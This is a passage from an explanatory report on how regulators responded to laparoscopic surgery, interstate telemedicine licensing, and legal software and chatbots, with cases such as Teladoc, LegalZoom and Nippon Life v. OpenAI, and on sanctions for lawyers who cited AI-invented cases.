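A slower start would have meant longer recoveries for many patients. In March 1990 three leading surgeons recommended confining the operation to specialised centres for the time being. If this had left 100,000 patients with the open operation instead, 400 to 500 of them would have avoided a bile duct injury, at the rates above. If Terblanche's estimate is right, the 100,000 patients would also have spent an extra 500,000 weeks recovering in total, or roughly 20 years for each injury avoided. People would disagree about whether to accept that trade, particularly as a rebuilt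 bile duct can cause trouble for life.

New York's approach would have delayed patients much less than a ban outside specialised centres. A surgeon who supervised three operations a week could train about ten colleagues a year, at 15 operations each. If 50 experienced surgeons had started at the beginning of 1990, and everyone they trained had gone on to teach at the same pace, there would have been about 6,000 trained surgeons by the end of 1991. This estimate is optimistic, because surgeons had little reason to train competitors in their own towns, but it suggests that many patients would have waited a year or two rather than indefinitely. Patients in small towns would have waited longest.

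A slower start would also have made the operation easier to test properly. A group in Cologne that began performing it in October 1989 soon planned a randomised trial, but ran an observational study instead. This was partly because surgeons had to master the technique before a fair comparison could begin, and by then many of them thought it unethical to assign patients to the old operation. The first randomised trial to show better results from the new operation appeared in 1992, when it was already the usual treatment.

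### How residency closed the gap

Residency programmes made training in laparoscopic gallbladder removal compulsory, which hospitals had mostly failed to do. Gibbs and Auerbach report that by about 2000 graduating residents had typically done more than 50 of these operations. Because residents operated under supervision, most surgeons now got past the dangerous early stage before they could practise alone. One study found that senior residents learning the operation had about the same complication rate as fully qualified surgeons, even though the residents' patients were more complex.

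Archer compared surgeons who finished residency between 1980 and 1990, and learned the technique afterwards, with those who finished between 1992 and 1998 and learned it as residents. In the older group, 37.6% reported at least one bile duct injury, compared with 26.5% in the younger group. The older surgeons had been in practice more than twice as long, but after adjusting for the number of operations, they were still 39% more likely to report an injury. Early injuries accounted for the difference. In both groups, about a third of injuries came after a surgeon's 200th operation. Archer attributed these later injuries to errors in technique rather than inexperience.

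*Beyond the learning curve*, by Halbert, Pagkratis and colleagues, traced about 157,000 New York patients from 2005–2010 through state records and found 125 who had needed surgery on a bile duct within a year. That injury rate, 0.08%, was about the same as the historical rate for open surgery. It leaves out injuries that healed or that doctors treated without surgery, so it is not directly comparable with the 0.6% in the 1993 survey. *Outcome trends and safety measures after 30 years of laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, which pooled studies from many hospitals, put bile duct injuries of any kind at 0.32% to 0.52%. Surgeons became safer, but the improvement was probably smaller than New York's figure suggests.

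Residency could not train surgeons who had already finished it, and the same problem returns with each new technique. Surgeons who could already remove gallbladders by laparoscope still needed 25 to 30 operations to become proficient at a laparoscopic treatment for acid reflux. Sheetz, Thumma and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Curve for Robotic-Assisted Cholecystectomy*, report that American surgeons' use of robots to remove gallbladders had grown more than 30-fold in a decade. Recent evidence suggested that bile duct injuries were more common with the robot than with ordinary laparoscopy, and some critics attributed the difference to surgeons still learning the technique.

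## Telemedicine: state medical licences and care over the internet

An American surgeon could take up the laparoscope under his existing licence, but a doctor who treats patients by telephone or video (telemedicine or telehealth) often needs another one. A medical licence is valid only in the state that issued it, and state law generally treats care as taking place where the patient is. If a Philadelphia doctor speaks from her office to a patient at home in New Jersey, she needs a New Jersey licence. She would not need one if the patient drove to her office.

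The rule lets patients complain to a board in their own state and gives that board power over the doctor. It caused few disputes in the early decades of telemedicine. According to the National Academies' *Telemedicine* (1996), most early projects stayed within one state, and those that crossed state lines involved federal agencies, which state licensing laws did not bind. By the mid-1990s doctors were using the technology more widely, and states began to pass laws about it.

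### Licences for doctors in other states

Most of the new laws stated explicitly that an out-of-state doctor needed a licence. Kumekawa (1999), in *Licensure Update*, counted 11 states with laws on telemedicine across state lines in January 1997 and about 20 with restrictive laws two years later. Few doctors were treating patients over the internet then, so this time the rules came before the technology spread.

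A few states offered a simpler licence to doctors from outside the state. In April 1997 Alabama created a three-year "special purpose" licence for doctors who treated its residents from elsewhere, which put them under the authority of its medical board, according to CLEAR's *Legislation Affecting Telemedicine Licensure (1995-1997)*. The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), which represents the boards nationally, had drafted a similar scheme in 1996. A doctor would send some basic information and a small fee, and the new state would check the doctor's record with the state that had already licensed them. *Government Technology* reported that the federation called this a "middle way", but that no legislature had yet adopted it. By 2013 only ten state boards issued such special licences, according to *Crossing the Telemedicine Chasm*.

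In the other states a doctor needed a full licence, with a separate application, fee and renewal for each state. Large companies could manage this. When the federation later proposed a faster process, Radiology Business' *Medical board federation proposes expedited licensing process* reported that vRad, which reads scans remotely, had 371 radiologists with 8,000 state licences between them, about 22 each, and employed 38 people to handle the paperwork. A psychiatrist with two patients who had moved away could not justify getting another licence for either of them.

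### Online pharmacies and the Ryan Haight Act

The licensing rules did little to stop people who ignored them. In the late 1990s, websites began selling prescription drugs to anyone who filled in a questionnaire. A doctor working for the site approved the order, often without speaking to the buyer. The customer, doctor, pharmacy and site owner might be in four different states, and each state board had power only over its own licence holders.

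In 2001 Ryan Haight, an 18-year-old Californian, died after taking hydrocodone, an opioid painkiller he had bought online. The doctor who prescribed it had never met him. Congress passed the Ryan Haight Online Pharmacy Consumer Protection Act in October 2008, seven years after his death and about a decade after online pharmacies appeared. The Act requires a doctor to examine a patient in person at least once before prescribing a controlled drug over the internet. Federal law restricts controlled drugs, such as opioids and stimulants, because people abuse them.

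The Act made some exceptions for telemedicine, including one for public health emergencies. It also allowed the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) to create a special registration for doctors who would prescribe these drugs without an in-person examination. The DEA had not created it by 2020, so most doctors could not use this route. States still decided what examination a doctor had to do before prescribing ordinary drugs such as antibiotics, and the best-known dispute over this was in Texas.

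### Texas and the telephone doctors

Teladoc, a company founded in Dallas in 2002, offers telephone consultations with doctors, mostly to people whose employers pay a subscription. The doctors who treated Texans held Texas licences, although some lived elsewhere. The dispute was therefore about whether a licensed doctor could prescribe for a patient he had never examined.

A 2003 Texas Medical Board rule required doctors, before prescribing, to establish a diagnosis through acceptable practices "such as" taking a history and performing a physical examination. In June 2011 the board wrote to Teladoc that the rule required a face-to-face examination. A state appeals court ruled in 2014 that the board had in effect rewritten its rule without following the required procedure. The board issued an emergency rule in January 2015, which a state judge blocked. In April it adopted a permanent version,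 due to take effect on June 3.

By then the Supreme Court's decision in the teeth-whitening case against North Carolina's dental board had given Teladoc a new argument. The board consisted of six dentists, a hygienist and a consumer, according to Faegre Drinker (2015). The Federal Trade Commission treated the board's letters to non-dentists as competitors acting together to shut out rivals. The board replied that it was a state agency, and federal antitrust law does not normally apply to a state's own policies.

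In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. Federal Trade Commission* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled six to three for the commission. It held that a practitioner-run board has antitrust immunity only if the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must review the substance of the board's decisions and have the power to veto or change them. Justice Alito, in dissent, said that a board created by the state to carry out state law was a state agency, whoever sat on it, and warned that courts would struggle to decide when practitioners "controlled" a board. The ruling left most American licensing boards open to similar suits but did not make their rules illegal. A board without immunity can still defend a restriction by showing that it helps patients more than it harms competition.

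Teladoc and two of its doctors sued the Texas board and its members on April 29, 2015, two months after the ruling. In *Teladoc, Inc. v. Texas Medical Board* (2015), Judge Robert Pitman set out the evidence on price and quality. The costs came from Teladoc's evidence, and the follow-up rates for the three conditions Teladoc treated most often came from a study of a large public employer in California.

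| Where the patient sought care | Average cost | Patients who needed follow-up care |
|---|---|---|
| Teladoc call | $40 | 6% |
| Doctor's office | $145 | 13% |
| Emergency room | $1,957 | 20% |

The board had said the same study found that telephone consultations could lead to misdiagnosis and more follow-up care. Ateev Mehrotra, one of the study's two researchers, swore that the board had quoted hypotheses from the introduction and presented them as results. The judge described the rest of the board's evidence as anecdotal. In one example, a Teladoc doctor had prescribed antibiotic drops for ear pain, and a physical examination later showed a sinus infection.

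The follow-up figures don't prove that doctors diagnose as well by telephone as in person. People who go to an emergency room are usually sicker than those who call a doctor, and the Californian employees who used Teladoc were younger and healthier than those who did not. Some callers may also have had problems that nobody found. But the board was defending a ban, and four years after its letter to Teladoc it could point to only a handful of poor outcomes. Its argument about continuity of care was stronger. Only about a third of Teladoc's patients agreed to have a record of the call sent to their regular doctor, though about half had no regular doctor.

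On May 29 Pitman blocked the rule until the case was decided. He noted that the board had chosen not to claim immunity at that stage, so his order did not settle whether Texas supervised it closely enough for immunity. He later refused to dismiss the suit, according to Health Law Advisor's *Another Setback for State Regulatory Boards*. The board appealed, then withdrew the appeal in 2016. In May 2017 the Texas legislature passed a law that let doctors take on new patients by video, or by telephone if they also had photographs or medical records. Teladoc dropped its suit that November, so no court ruled on whether the board had broken antitrust law.

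The board did little to slow Teladoc in the meantime. The company's revenue quadrupled between 2012 and 2014, and Texas provided 23% of it in 2014. But some of its doctors declined to continue because of the fight, and the company's bankers warned that a planned sale of shares would not go ahead if the rule took effect.

### The Interstate Medical Licensure Compact

While Texas was fighting Teladoc, the medical boards were working on the problem of multiple licences. In April 2013, delegates to the federation resolved to explore a compact, an agreement that each member state passes as law. *The Interstate Medical Licensure Compact Commission* (Smith, 2020), by the commission's executive director, describes the principles they published that October. Care would still count as taking place where the patient was, each state would keep its authority over doctors, and any member state could revoke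 a licence. The federation finished the text in 2014, and the compact took effect when the seventh state joined in the spring of 2015. Colorado issued the first licence under the compact, to a Wisconsin doctor, on April 20, 2017.

Under the Interstate Medical Licensure Compact, a doctor applies through the state where he mainly practises. That state checks his education, exams and criminal record, then issues a letter of qualification valid for a year. He then chooses other states, and each issues its own full licence and charges its own fee. O'Reilly's *What's the Interstate Medical Licensure Compact?* gives the application cost as $700 and the average wait for the letter as 38 days. A doctor with any disciplinary action against his licence cannot take part.

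The compact saves doctors paperwork and preserves the power of the state boards. The American Medical Association openly acknowledged the second purpose, calling the compact "the first line of defense" against proposals for a federal telemedicine licence. A federal licence would have spared doctors the separate applications and fees entirely but taken authority away from the states.

Use of the compact grew slowly at first and then quickly. States issued three licences through it in its first month and 3,633 in March 2026, by which time the total had passed 200,000 and 44 states had joined. In North Carolina, which became an active member in January 2026, nearly 1,400 doctors applied through the compact in five months and got their licences in under ten days on average, according to the North Carolina Medical Board's *IMLC's impact on NC* (2026). Only a minority use the compact, however.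 *Impact of state telehealth policies on telehealth use among patients* reports that fewer than 0.5% of clinicians had used it and that more than three-quarters of health professionals held a licence in only one state.

### The waivers of 2020

The federal government declared a public health emergency over COVID-19 on January 31, 2020. By the end of March, Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and disabled Americans, had widened its telehealth coverage, and states were suspending their licensing rules. Most states relaxed the rules themselves within weeks, whereas the boards had taken four years to get from a resolution to the first compact licence.

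*Interstate Telehealth Use By Medicare Beneficiaries Before And After COVID-19 Licensure Waivers* (Andino, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) counts all fifty states as having allowed care by out-of-state doctors, though the terms varied. Arkansas admitted only doctors from the six neighbouring states, and only for patients they already treated. Alabama required doctors to apply for an emergency licence. FSMB's *U.S. States and Territories Modifying Requirements for Telehealth in Response to COVID-19* (2020) listed 41 states with waivers in December 2020 and seven without.

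Medicare paid for 53 million telehealth encounters between April and December 2020, about ten times the 5 million in the same months of 2019, according to Open Minds' *Medicare Telehealth Usage Increased Tenfold During COVID-19*. The licence waivers cannot explain most of this increase, because patients were also avoiding clinics and Medicare had changed what it paid for. Before the pandemic, Medicare generally covered telehealth only for rural patients, who also had to travel to a health facility for the call, according to ASPE, a research office in the federal health department.

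Andino and colleagues measured out-of-state telehealth visits in a random 20% sample of patients in traditional Medicare. These visits rose from a typical 1,611 a quarter in 2017–19 to 171,754 in the second quarter of 2020, then settled near 100,000, but their share of all telehealth fell from 8% to 5%. If licences had been the main barrier to telemedicine, that share should have risen when states waived the licence requirements. Out-of-state telehealth made up only 0.8% of all outpatient visits in 2020.

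*Receipt of Out-of-State Telemedicine Visits* (Mehrotra, Huskamp and colleagues, 2022) used every traditional Medicare claim from the first half of 2021. People living within 15 miles of a state border made up a third of telehealth patients but received 57% of out-of-state visits. In the District of Columbia, 38.5% of telehealth visits were with a doctor elsewhere, nearly always in Maryland or Virginia. In about 63% of all out-of-state visits, the patient had seen the same clinician in person within the previous two years. Patients with out-of-state visits were more likely to live in rural areas (34% against 21%), and cancer patients used these visits more than other patients.

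These results are evidence against one of the boards' fears, that national companies would use telehealth to take patients away from local doctors. Most out-of-state care among older patients continued an existing relationship online. Younger patients may be different. Bressman, Werner and colleagues (2023), in *Expiration of State Licensure Waivers and Out-of-State Telemedicine Relationships*, studied about 45,000 people insured by Elevance Health, with an average age of 40. Of their out-of-state telemedicine relationships, 43% were with a clinician more than 500 miles away, and only 40% had a recorded visit from before the pandemic. National companies probably account for some of these relationships.

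Both Medicare studies also undercount out-of-state visits, because they relied on patients' recorded addresses. Shah, Mehrotra and Bressman (2025), in *Prevalence of interstate telehealth comparing internet protocol and home address*, used patients' internet addresses to locate them during 150,343 primary care visits at one health system. The share of visits that were out of state was 10.1% by home address and 19.2% by internet address. These shares are unusually high because the health system is close to two state borders, but the gap between them suggests that doctors often treat patients in another state without knowing it. Shah and colleagues add that doctors are supposed to check where the patient is, and that boards rarely enforce this.

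Several states also dropped the requirement that a doctor already know the patient. Koumpias, Fleming and Lin (2024), in *Association of licensure and relationship requirement waivers*, compared patients in three Midwestern metropolitan areas that straddle state lines. Illinois had waived only the licence rule, while its neighbours had waived both. Waiving the relationship rule as well raised the share of out-of-state mental health visits held online by about six percentage points, but it had no detectable effect on new patients, the group it was meant to help. The sample included only people with an in-person mental health visit in 2019, so it left out those seeking care for the first time.

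These studies counted visits and did not measure whether patients got better or worse, so they provide a good deal of evidence about access to care and almost none about its quality.

### What lapsed and what stayed

Most of the waivers ended within about three years. The Alliance for Connected Care's *State Emergency Declarations Telehealth and Licensure Flexibilities During and Post COVID-19* (2022) listed 24 states with licence flexibilities in March 2022, and a later edition listed nine that December. By May 2023 FSMB listed two, plus a third that had closed its waiver to new applicants.

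Bressman and colleagues compared three states where waivers expired in mid-2021 with five where they continued. Where waivers expired, the odds that a patient saw the same out-of-state clinician again over the following year were 24% lower, and 35% lower if the patient and clinician were more than 200 miles apart. This drop did not occur when the clinician also held a licence in the patient's state, which suggests that the licence requirement caused it.

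Bressman and colleagues also found that the odds of an in-person visit fell by 27%, while the odds of a telemedicine visit fell by only 10%, which makes the size of the effect uncertain. In-person visits in the doctor's own state never required a waiver, so the loss of one should not have directly reduced them. Some patients may have given up on a doctor they could no longer see online. But the two groups of states also differed in other ways, and patients in the states with expired waivers already lived farther from their clinicians. The small fall in telemedicine visits also suggests that many doctors continued them without the required licence. Bressman and colleagues think many of these doctors did not know that the rules had changed.

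Some patients make a trip that helps nobody in order to comply with state licensing rules. *Regulation and Compliance in Telemedicine* describes patients who drive just over the state line, park, and hold the video call from the car.

Some states made cross-border care permanent. *Comparison of States with Permanent Interstate Telemedicine* (2025) lists 21 with a permanent route other than the compact, the same number that FSMB gave in May 2023. Nine issue a telemedicine licence or permit, eight use registration or something similar, and four recognise the licences of nearby states. Florida's registration is free, but the doctor must have had no discipline in the past five years, carry insurance, and not open an office in the state. Arizona charges a fee and requires registered doctors to accept its authority over complaints. Colorado opened a register in January 2026. But Alabama abolished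 its special-purpose licence in 2022 and now requires a full licence, except for doctors who treat Alabama patients on fewer than ten days a year or treat fewer than ten of them a year.

### Access against overprescribing

The boards' best argument for keeping control over cross-border care is that they cannot easily investigate or discipline a doctor they have never licensed. A distant doctor may also have no local hospital to send a patient to when something goes wrong. Registration mostly solves the first problem, because a registered doctor accepts the authority of the patient's state. Neither registration nor a full licence solves the second, since a fully licensed doctor can still live a thousand miles away.

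Overprescribing is a more serious worry, and the pandemic gave the boards evidence for it. In March 2020 the DEA used the emergency exception in the Ryan Haight Act to let doctors prescribe controlled drugs without an in-person examination. Companies soon began advertising online treatment for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, which doctors often treat with stimulants such as Adderall. In June 2024 federal prosecutors charged the founder and the clinical president of one such company, Done Global. They alleged that it had arranged prescriptions for more than 40 million stimulant pills, kept first appointments short, and discouraged follow-up visits by refilling prescriptions automatically. A federal jury convicted both in November 2025.

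Done's business depended on the waiver of the in-person examination. State licence rules would not have stopped it, because a company can hire prescribers licensed in each state, as Teladoc did. The case is therefore a stronger argument for stricter rules on controlled drugs than for requiring a licence in each state. It is also weak evidence about Teladoc's doctors, who by the company's account did not prescribe controlled drugs.

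An in-person rule also cuts off patients who need controlled drugs and live far from a specialist. In January 2025 the DEA proposed the special registration that Congress had provided for in 2008. The agency's pandemic exemption from the in-person rule for controlled drugs has outlasted nearly all of the states' licence waivers and runs until December 31, 2026, according to Prospyr's *Telehealth Licensing Requirements by State (2026)*.

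## Legal documents by software: from will-writing programs to chatbots

Teladoc's doctors held Texas licences when the state's medical board objected to them, but a company that sells legal software often has no licensed lawyer who deals with the customer. In 1985 Nolo Press, a publisher in Berkeley, California, began selling WillMaker, a program that let people write their own wills. American courts and legislatures took decades to decide whether the seller of such a program was practising law without a licence, and chatbots have raised the question again.

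### What the law forbids, and who enforces it

Every American state forbids unlicensed people to practise law, generally under rules older than the computer. Illinois has barred unlicensed individuals since the mid-1800s and corporations since 1917 (Kalish, 2026, *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*). The definitions of legal practice are very broad. Missouri's covers paid help in drawing up any document that affects someone's legal rights.

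Enforcement of the rules against practising law without a licence varies by state. In Texas, a committee appointed by the state Supreme Court investigates offenders and takes them to court. In North Carolina, the State Bar, which licenses lawyers, also pursues offenders. Missouri caps the fine at $100 but lets customers sue for three times what they paid, which is a much bigger threat to a company with thousands of customers.

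Courts generally let anyone sell legal information but reserve advice on a person's own case for lawyers. In 1978 the Florida Supreme Court ruled that Marilyn Brumbaugh, who typed divorce papers for customers, could sell forms and type what customers had written on them but could not correct their mistakes. Missouri's Supreme Court adopted the same reasoning that year and allowed a company to sell divorce kits of blank forms and instructions, as long as the sellers gave no personal advice.

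Missouri's judges said in 1952 that the rule against nonlawyers practising law existed to protect the public from incompetent advisers, not to protect lawyers from competition. In the same case they let estate agents fill in standard deeds, provided they didn't charge extra for it. Agents could make the same mistakes whether or not they charged, so the ban on fees probably helped lawyers more than home buyers.

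### Texas bans a program for five months

Parsons Technology sold Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that helped users prepare their own legal documents. On January 22, 1999, Barefoot Sanders, a federal judge in Dallas, ruled for the state's unauthorised-practice committee that selling the program was unauthorised practice of law, and banned its sale in Texas. Texas courts had already gone further than most in 1992, when an appeals court in Dallas held that a self-help book on wills broke the law because its author was not a lawyer. The committee's Dallas branch was also investigating Nolo's software.

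State legislators soon took up a bill to exempt such products, and the House Research Organization's *Exemptions for legal self-help materials from law practice definition* (1999) set out the arguments. Supporters said that nobody had documented a consumer complaint about self-help legal materials, while complaints about lawyers were common. They added that the committee singled out the best-known programs and websites because there were far too many to police. Opponents worried about "cyber lawyers", interactive videos in which a lawyer or an actor questioned the user and gave an opinion. They wanted these to meet the same licensing requirements as live lawyers, because clients can sue a bad lawyer or complain to the State Bar but have no such remedy against a bad program.

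The lack of complaints was weaker evidence than it seemed. A mistake in a will usually comes to light after the person who wrote it has died, and the relatives may never learn that a program caused it.

The legislature's exemption took effect immediately. Texas law no longer treats selling legal books, software or websites as the practice of law if the products state "clearly and conspicuously" that they do not replace an attorney's advice. On June 29 the Fifth Circuit cancelled the ban in *Unauthorized Practice of Law Committee v. Parsons Technology Inc* (1999). The ban had lasted five months at most, and only in Texas. The exemption, the first rule, came 14 years after WillMaker. It relied on a warning to buyers and did not require anyone to check that a program stated Texas law correctly.

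### LegalZoom in Missouri

LegalZoom, a Californian company, began selling legal documents over the internet in 2001. Customers answered an online questionnaire that skipped irrelevant questions, so a woman who said she had no children was not asked about them again. Software put the answers into a template written by lawyers from outside Missouri. Employees then checked the spelling, names and page breaks and mailed the document to the customer, who did not see it until it arrived.

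Todd Janson, who had paid $121.95 for a will, sued LegalZoom in December 2009 on behalf of its Missouri customers. The plaintiffs argued that the company had no right to charge for preparing the documents, and did not claim that any were faulty.

In *Janson v. LegalZoom.com, Inc* (2011), Judge Nanette Laughrey of the US District Court for the Western District of Missouri refused to end most of the case before trial. She held that LegalZoom could sell blank forms online, as others sold paper divorce kits. But the company advertised that "LegalZoom takes over" once customers had answered some questions, and in her view it then did what a lawyer does. She relied on the fact that LegalZoom's employees had programmed the questionnaire to follow Missouri law and checked customers' answers. She reasoned that a computer in California cannot prepare a legal document unless a person has programmed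 it to.

Gillian Hadfield, a law professor, criticised the LegalZoom ruling in *Gillian Hadfield on Evidence-based Regulation for Law* (Truth on the Market, 2011). She pointed out that the company's employees looked for spelling errors and inconsistencies, and did not judge whether a customer had asked for the right form or given a sensible answer. The judge found a "clear risk" of incompetent service, although nobody had shown her a defective will. The judge's reasoning also gave companies a reason not to check documents, because LegalZoom's checks made its documents more reliable but also made it look more like an unlicensed law firm.

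The two sides settled that August, 11 days before trial. The plaintiffs' *Suggestions in Support of Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement Agreement* put the deal at $6 million before legal fees. Customers from December 2007 onwards who made a claim would receive about 163% of what they had paid, and earlier customers about 54%.

LegalZoom also agreed to have a Missouri lawyer review its templates, to show customers a sample document, and to offer each buyer a free phone consultation with a Missouri lawyer. It dropped the phrase "LegalZoom takes over". It could keep selling in the state, as the ABA Journal reported in *LegalZoom Can Continue to Offer Documents in Missouri Under Proposed Settlement*. The year before, it had agreed with Washington State's attorney general not to give individual advice on filling in forms.

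### North Carolina writes the conditions into law

In 2008 the North Carolina State Bar told LegalZoom to stop selling documents in the state, but the company continued. In 2011 LegalZoom sued for a ruling that its service was legal, and the bar counterclaimed that the service was the practice of law. In 2015, soon after the Supreme Court ruled against the state's dental board, LegalZoom also filed an antitrust suit against the bar.

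LegalZoom and the North Carolina State Bar settled their lawsuit in October 2015 (*LegalZoom.com, Inc. v. N.C. State Bar*, North Carolina Superior Court). The bar accepted that providing software that turns a customer's answers into a document is not practising law, as long as the company met six conditions. Both sides also promised to lobby for a bill to the same effect, which the legislature enacted in 2016 as the North Carolina General Statutes' *Exemption and additional requirements for website providers*.

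The statute applies to all such companies, not only LegalZoom. Customers must be able to see the blank template or the finished document before they pay. A North Carolina lawyer must have reviewed every part of every template. The company must warn customers that the forms do not replace a lawyer, have a complaints procedure, and register with the bar each year for a small fee. The bar may not refuse to register anyone. A company also may not disclaim liability or limit the damages a customer can recover. This protects customers much better than the Texas label does, because it provides the remedy that opponents of the Texas bill had found missing.

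| Dispute | What the company had to change | Did sales stop? |
|---|---|---|
| Texas, Quicken Family Lawyer, 1999 | Add a clear notice that the program does not replace a lawyer | In Texas only, for at most five months |
| Washington State, LegalZoom, 2010 | Stop individual advice on forms; add a notice when comparing its prices with lawyers' | No |
| Missouri, LegalZoom, 2011 | Pay past customers; have a local lawyer review templates; offer a free consultation; drop some slogans | No |
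| North Carolina, LegalZoom, 2015–16 | Show the document before payment; have a local lawyer review templates; accept liability; register | No |

In each dispute, the rules pushed the software into a form the authorities would accept but hardly slowed it. The conditions suited programs that filled in templates. A chatbot writes each answer afresh, so a lawyer has no template to review, and a company would have to change how its chatbot works to qualify for North Carolina's exemption. The Texas exemption is easier to satisfy because it covers any "computer software" that carries the required notice.

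### Unauthorised-practice claims against AI companies

DoNotPay, an American company that started by helping drivers contest parking tickets, later advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". In January 2023 its founder planned to have the program coach a defendant in traffic court through an earpiece. He dropped the plan after state bar officials, by his account, threatened him with prosecution.

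In September 2024 the Federal Trade Commission charged DoNotPay with deceptive advertising, without deciding what counts as practising law. According to the FTC, the company had never tested whether its "AI lawyer" performed as well as a human one, and had hired no lawyers to check its legal features. Under an order made final in early 2025, DoNotPay had to pay $193,000 and warn people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. It may stay in business without a licence, but the order bars it from claiming without evidence that it can replace any professional service.

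A lawsuit accusing OpenAI of practicing law without a license tests the licensing laws more directly. Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability insurance claim in January 2024. About a year later she asked her lawyer to reopen the case, and he told her the settlement ruled that out. She then turned to ChatGPT. According to the ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*, the insurer alleges that she used it to prepare 21 motions, a subpoena and eight notices and statements, and then to start a new lawsuit.

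The insurer, Nippon Life, sued OpenAI in Chicago in March 2026. *Nippon v. Open AI Complaint* (2026) accuses the company of unlicensed practice of law, abuse of process, and encouraging Dela Torre to break her settlement. The insurer is seeking $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, according to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*.

OpenAI asked the court in May to dismiss the case. It argued that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and cannot practise law, and that people who misuse it to file bad motions are responsible for those motions, according to The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer's Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice* (2026). The case was still pending in October. Kalish notes that the insurer relied on the older Illinois statute, written for individuals, although the 1917 ban on corporations selling legal services is the more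 obvious fit.

The Missouri ruling would help both sides if the Illinois judge found it persuasive. No OpenAI employee reviewed Dela Torre's papers or programmed in the law on settlements, and Judge Laughrey had relied heavily on that kind of human work. But she also saw little difference between a lawyer and a program that questions a customer and drafts a document from the answers, and many people use ChatGPT much like this.

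The plaintiff is also unusual, because licensing laws protect clients and here the client's opponent is suing. The insurer did have to pay to answer every filing. Lawyers spare their clients' opponents much of this expense because a court can punish lawyers for filing hopeless motions, and Dela Torre's own lawyer had declined to reopen the case. A chatbot's maker has no comparable duty unless a court or legislature creates one.

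Israel's bar pursued a much smaller target, LoFrayer, an app that uses AI to help drivers appeal against parking tickets. In June 2026 the bar's committee for the defence of the profession gave David Popovich three days to take the app down, arguing that only lawyers may give legal advice. Popovich refused and accused the bar of protecting its own financial interests, according to Dobrovitsky (2026), in *Bar Association Demands Closure of Startup That Helps Cancel Parking Tickets*. Silon (2026) reported in *The AI Startup Learned Fast* that the bar promised to fight "to the end" and that people in the industry thought the case could threaten similar ventures. The bar's argument about protecting the public is weakest here, since few drivers would pay a lawyer to contest a parking ticket.

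### Lawyers who use AI

The profession moved much faster to regulate lawyers' own use of AI, because courts and bars already had power over them. The first rule came about six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, though it covered a single courtroom. In May 2023 Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Dallas, began requiring lawyers in his court to certify either that they had not used generative AI in their filings or that a person had checked its output. A month later a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented.

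The American Bar Association issued its first formal opinion on generative AI, Formal Opinion 512, in July 2024. It advises lawyers to understand the limits of the tools they use and to check the output as closely as the task requires. A lawyer should get a client's informed consent before entering confidential information into a tool that learns from what users type, and a standard clause in the engagement letter is not enough. Lawyers who charge by the hour may bill only for the time they spend, even if the work would have taken much longer without AI. The opinion is not binding, but it interprets duties that most states already enforce.

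Israel's bar took a similar position in September 2026. Its ethics committee told the country's 100,000 lawyers that they may use AI as a tool but may not hand over legal decisions to it, let it give independent advice, or give it confidential information without close supervision, according to Dobrovitsky's *You Must Not Let AI Agents Run Your Case* (2026).

These rules have not stopped lawyers from citing cases that do not exist. Damien Charlotin, a researcher who keeps a public list of court decisions about invented material, had recorded more than 500 by November 2025, though his count also includes filings by people without lawyers. A federal judge removed a California lawyer from an insurance dispute in Massachusetts and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs after he relied on false citations in three filings, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning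 'Our Collective Character'*.

In December 2026 an Israeli court ordered a lawyer to pay 5,000 shekels over precedents that AI had made up, and held that an apology may reduce such a payment but cannot remove it (NEWSru.co.il, *Court Orders Lawyer to Pay 5,000 Shekels for Precedents Invented by AI*, 2026). Penalties of this size are small compared with the fees in a large case, and checking a citation takes minutes. Many lawyers penalized this way probably did not expect the software to invent a case, so a larger fine might not have changed what they did.

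### Licensing the firm

Some regulators have allowed AI to provide legal services by approving a firm that is responsible for its work. In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, approved Garfield.Law, whose AI helps businesses recover small debts through the courts. The firm's solicitors are responsible for what the system produces, and the firm designed it not to suggest case law, which chatbots are known to invent. The approval came between two and three years after ChatGPT's release. Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence-based law firm wins in court* (2026) called the approval a landmark decision.

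English law reserves only certain tasks, such as conducting a lawsuit, for authorised people, and anyone may give legal advice. A company that offered only a chatbot for legal questions would therefore generally not need approval. The regulator's decision on Garfield.Law mattered because the company wanted to handle court claims.

Arizona and Utah loosened the rules on who may run a legal business before ChatGPT existed. Since January 2021 Arizona has allowed non-lawyers to own law firms, under a separate licence that requires a lawyer to oversee compliance. This makes it easier for a technology company to invest in a law firm, but lawyers must still take responsibility for the legal work.

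In August 2020, Utah's Supreme Court opened a regulatory sandbox in which approved companies can provide legal services through software or people who are not lawyers, and must report data on complaints. The court planned a two-year trial and later extended it to seven years. Companies in the sandbox have permission before they start selling, whereas LegalZoom sold documents for years without knowing whether it was breaking the law.

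### Accountability, and people with no lawyer

The bars' best argument is that someone must be accountable for legal advice. A lawyer has to pass an exam, and can lose their licence for revealing a client's secrets or failing to put the client's interests first. People who confide in a chatbot lack some of these protections. A federal court in New York has ruled that conversations with chatbots are not privileged, according to i24NEWS's *Courtroom 'hallucinations'* (2026), so an opponent may be able to use them as evidence.

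It is not obvious how to hold software to the same standard. Haupt argues in *Governing A.I.'s Professional Advice* that licensing can work for AI, since the purpose of licensing is to ensure competence, and that systems which advise people without supervision should need a licence in advance. Discipline is harder to apply because the threat of punishment will not change a program's behaviour, as it might a lawyer's, and punishing the programmers makes less sense the more a system depends on what it has learned for itself.

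One answer is to place the duties on companies. An opinion piece that CLEAR summarised in *Licensing questions when AI provides "professional advice"* proposes that those who develop or deploy AI for professional purposes should test its accuracy, disclose its limits, keep records and pay for foreseeable harm. North Carolina has applied the last of these duties to document websites since 2016.

Critics of the bars reply that most of the people affected didn't have a lawyer in the first place. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, estimated in *The Justice Gap* (2022) that low-income Americans get no legal help, or not enough, with 92% of their substantial civil legal problems. Demand for cheaper legal help extends well beyond the poor. In a Harris poll cited in *Unauthorized Practice of Law Claims Against LegalZoom* (2019), 76% of Americans aged 18 to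 54 said they would use online legal services to save money.

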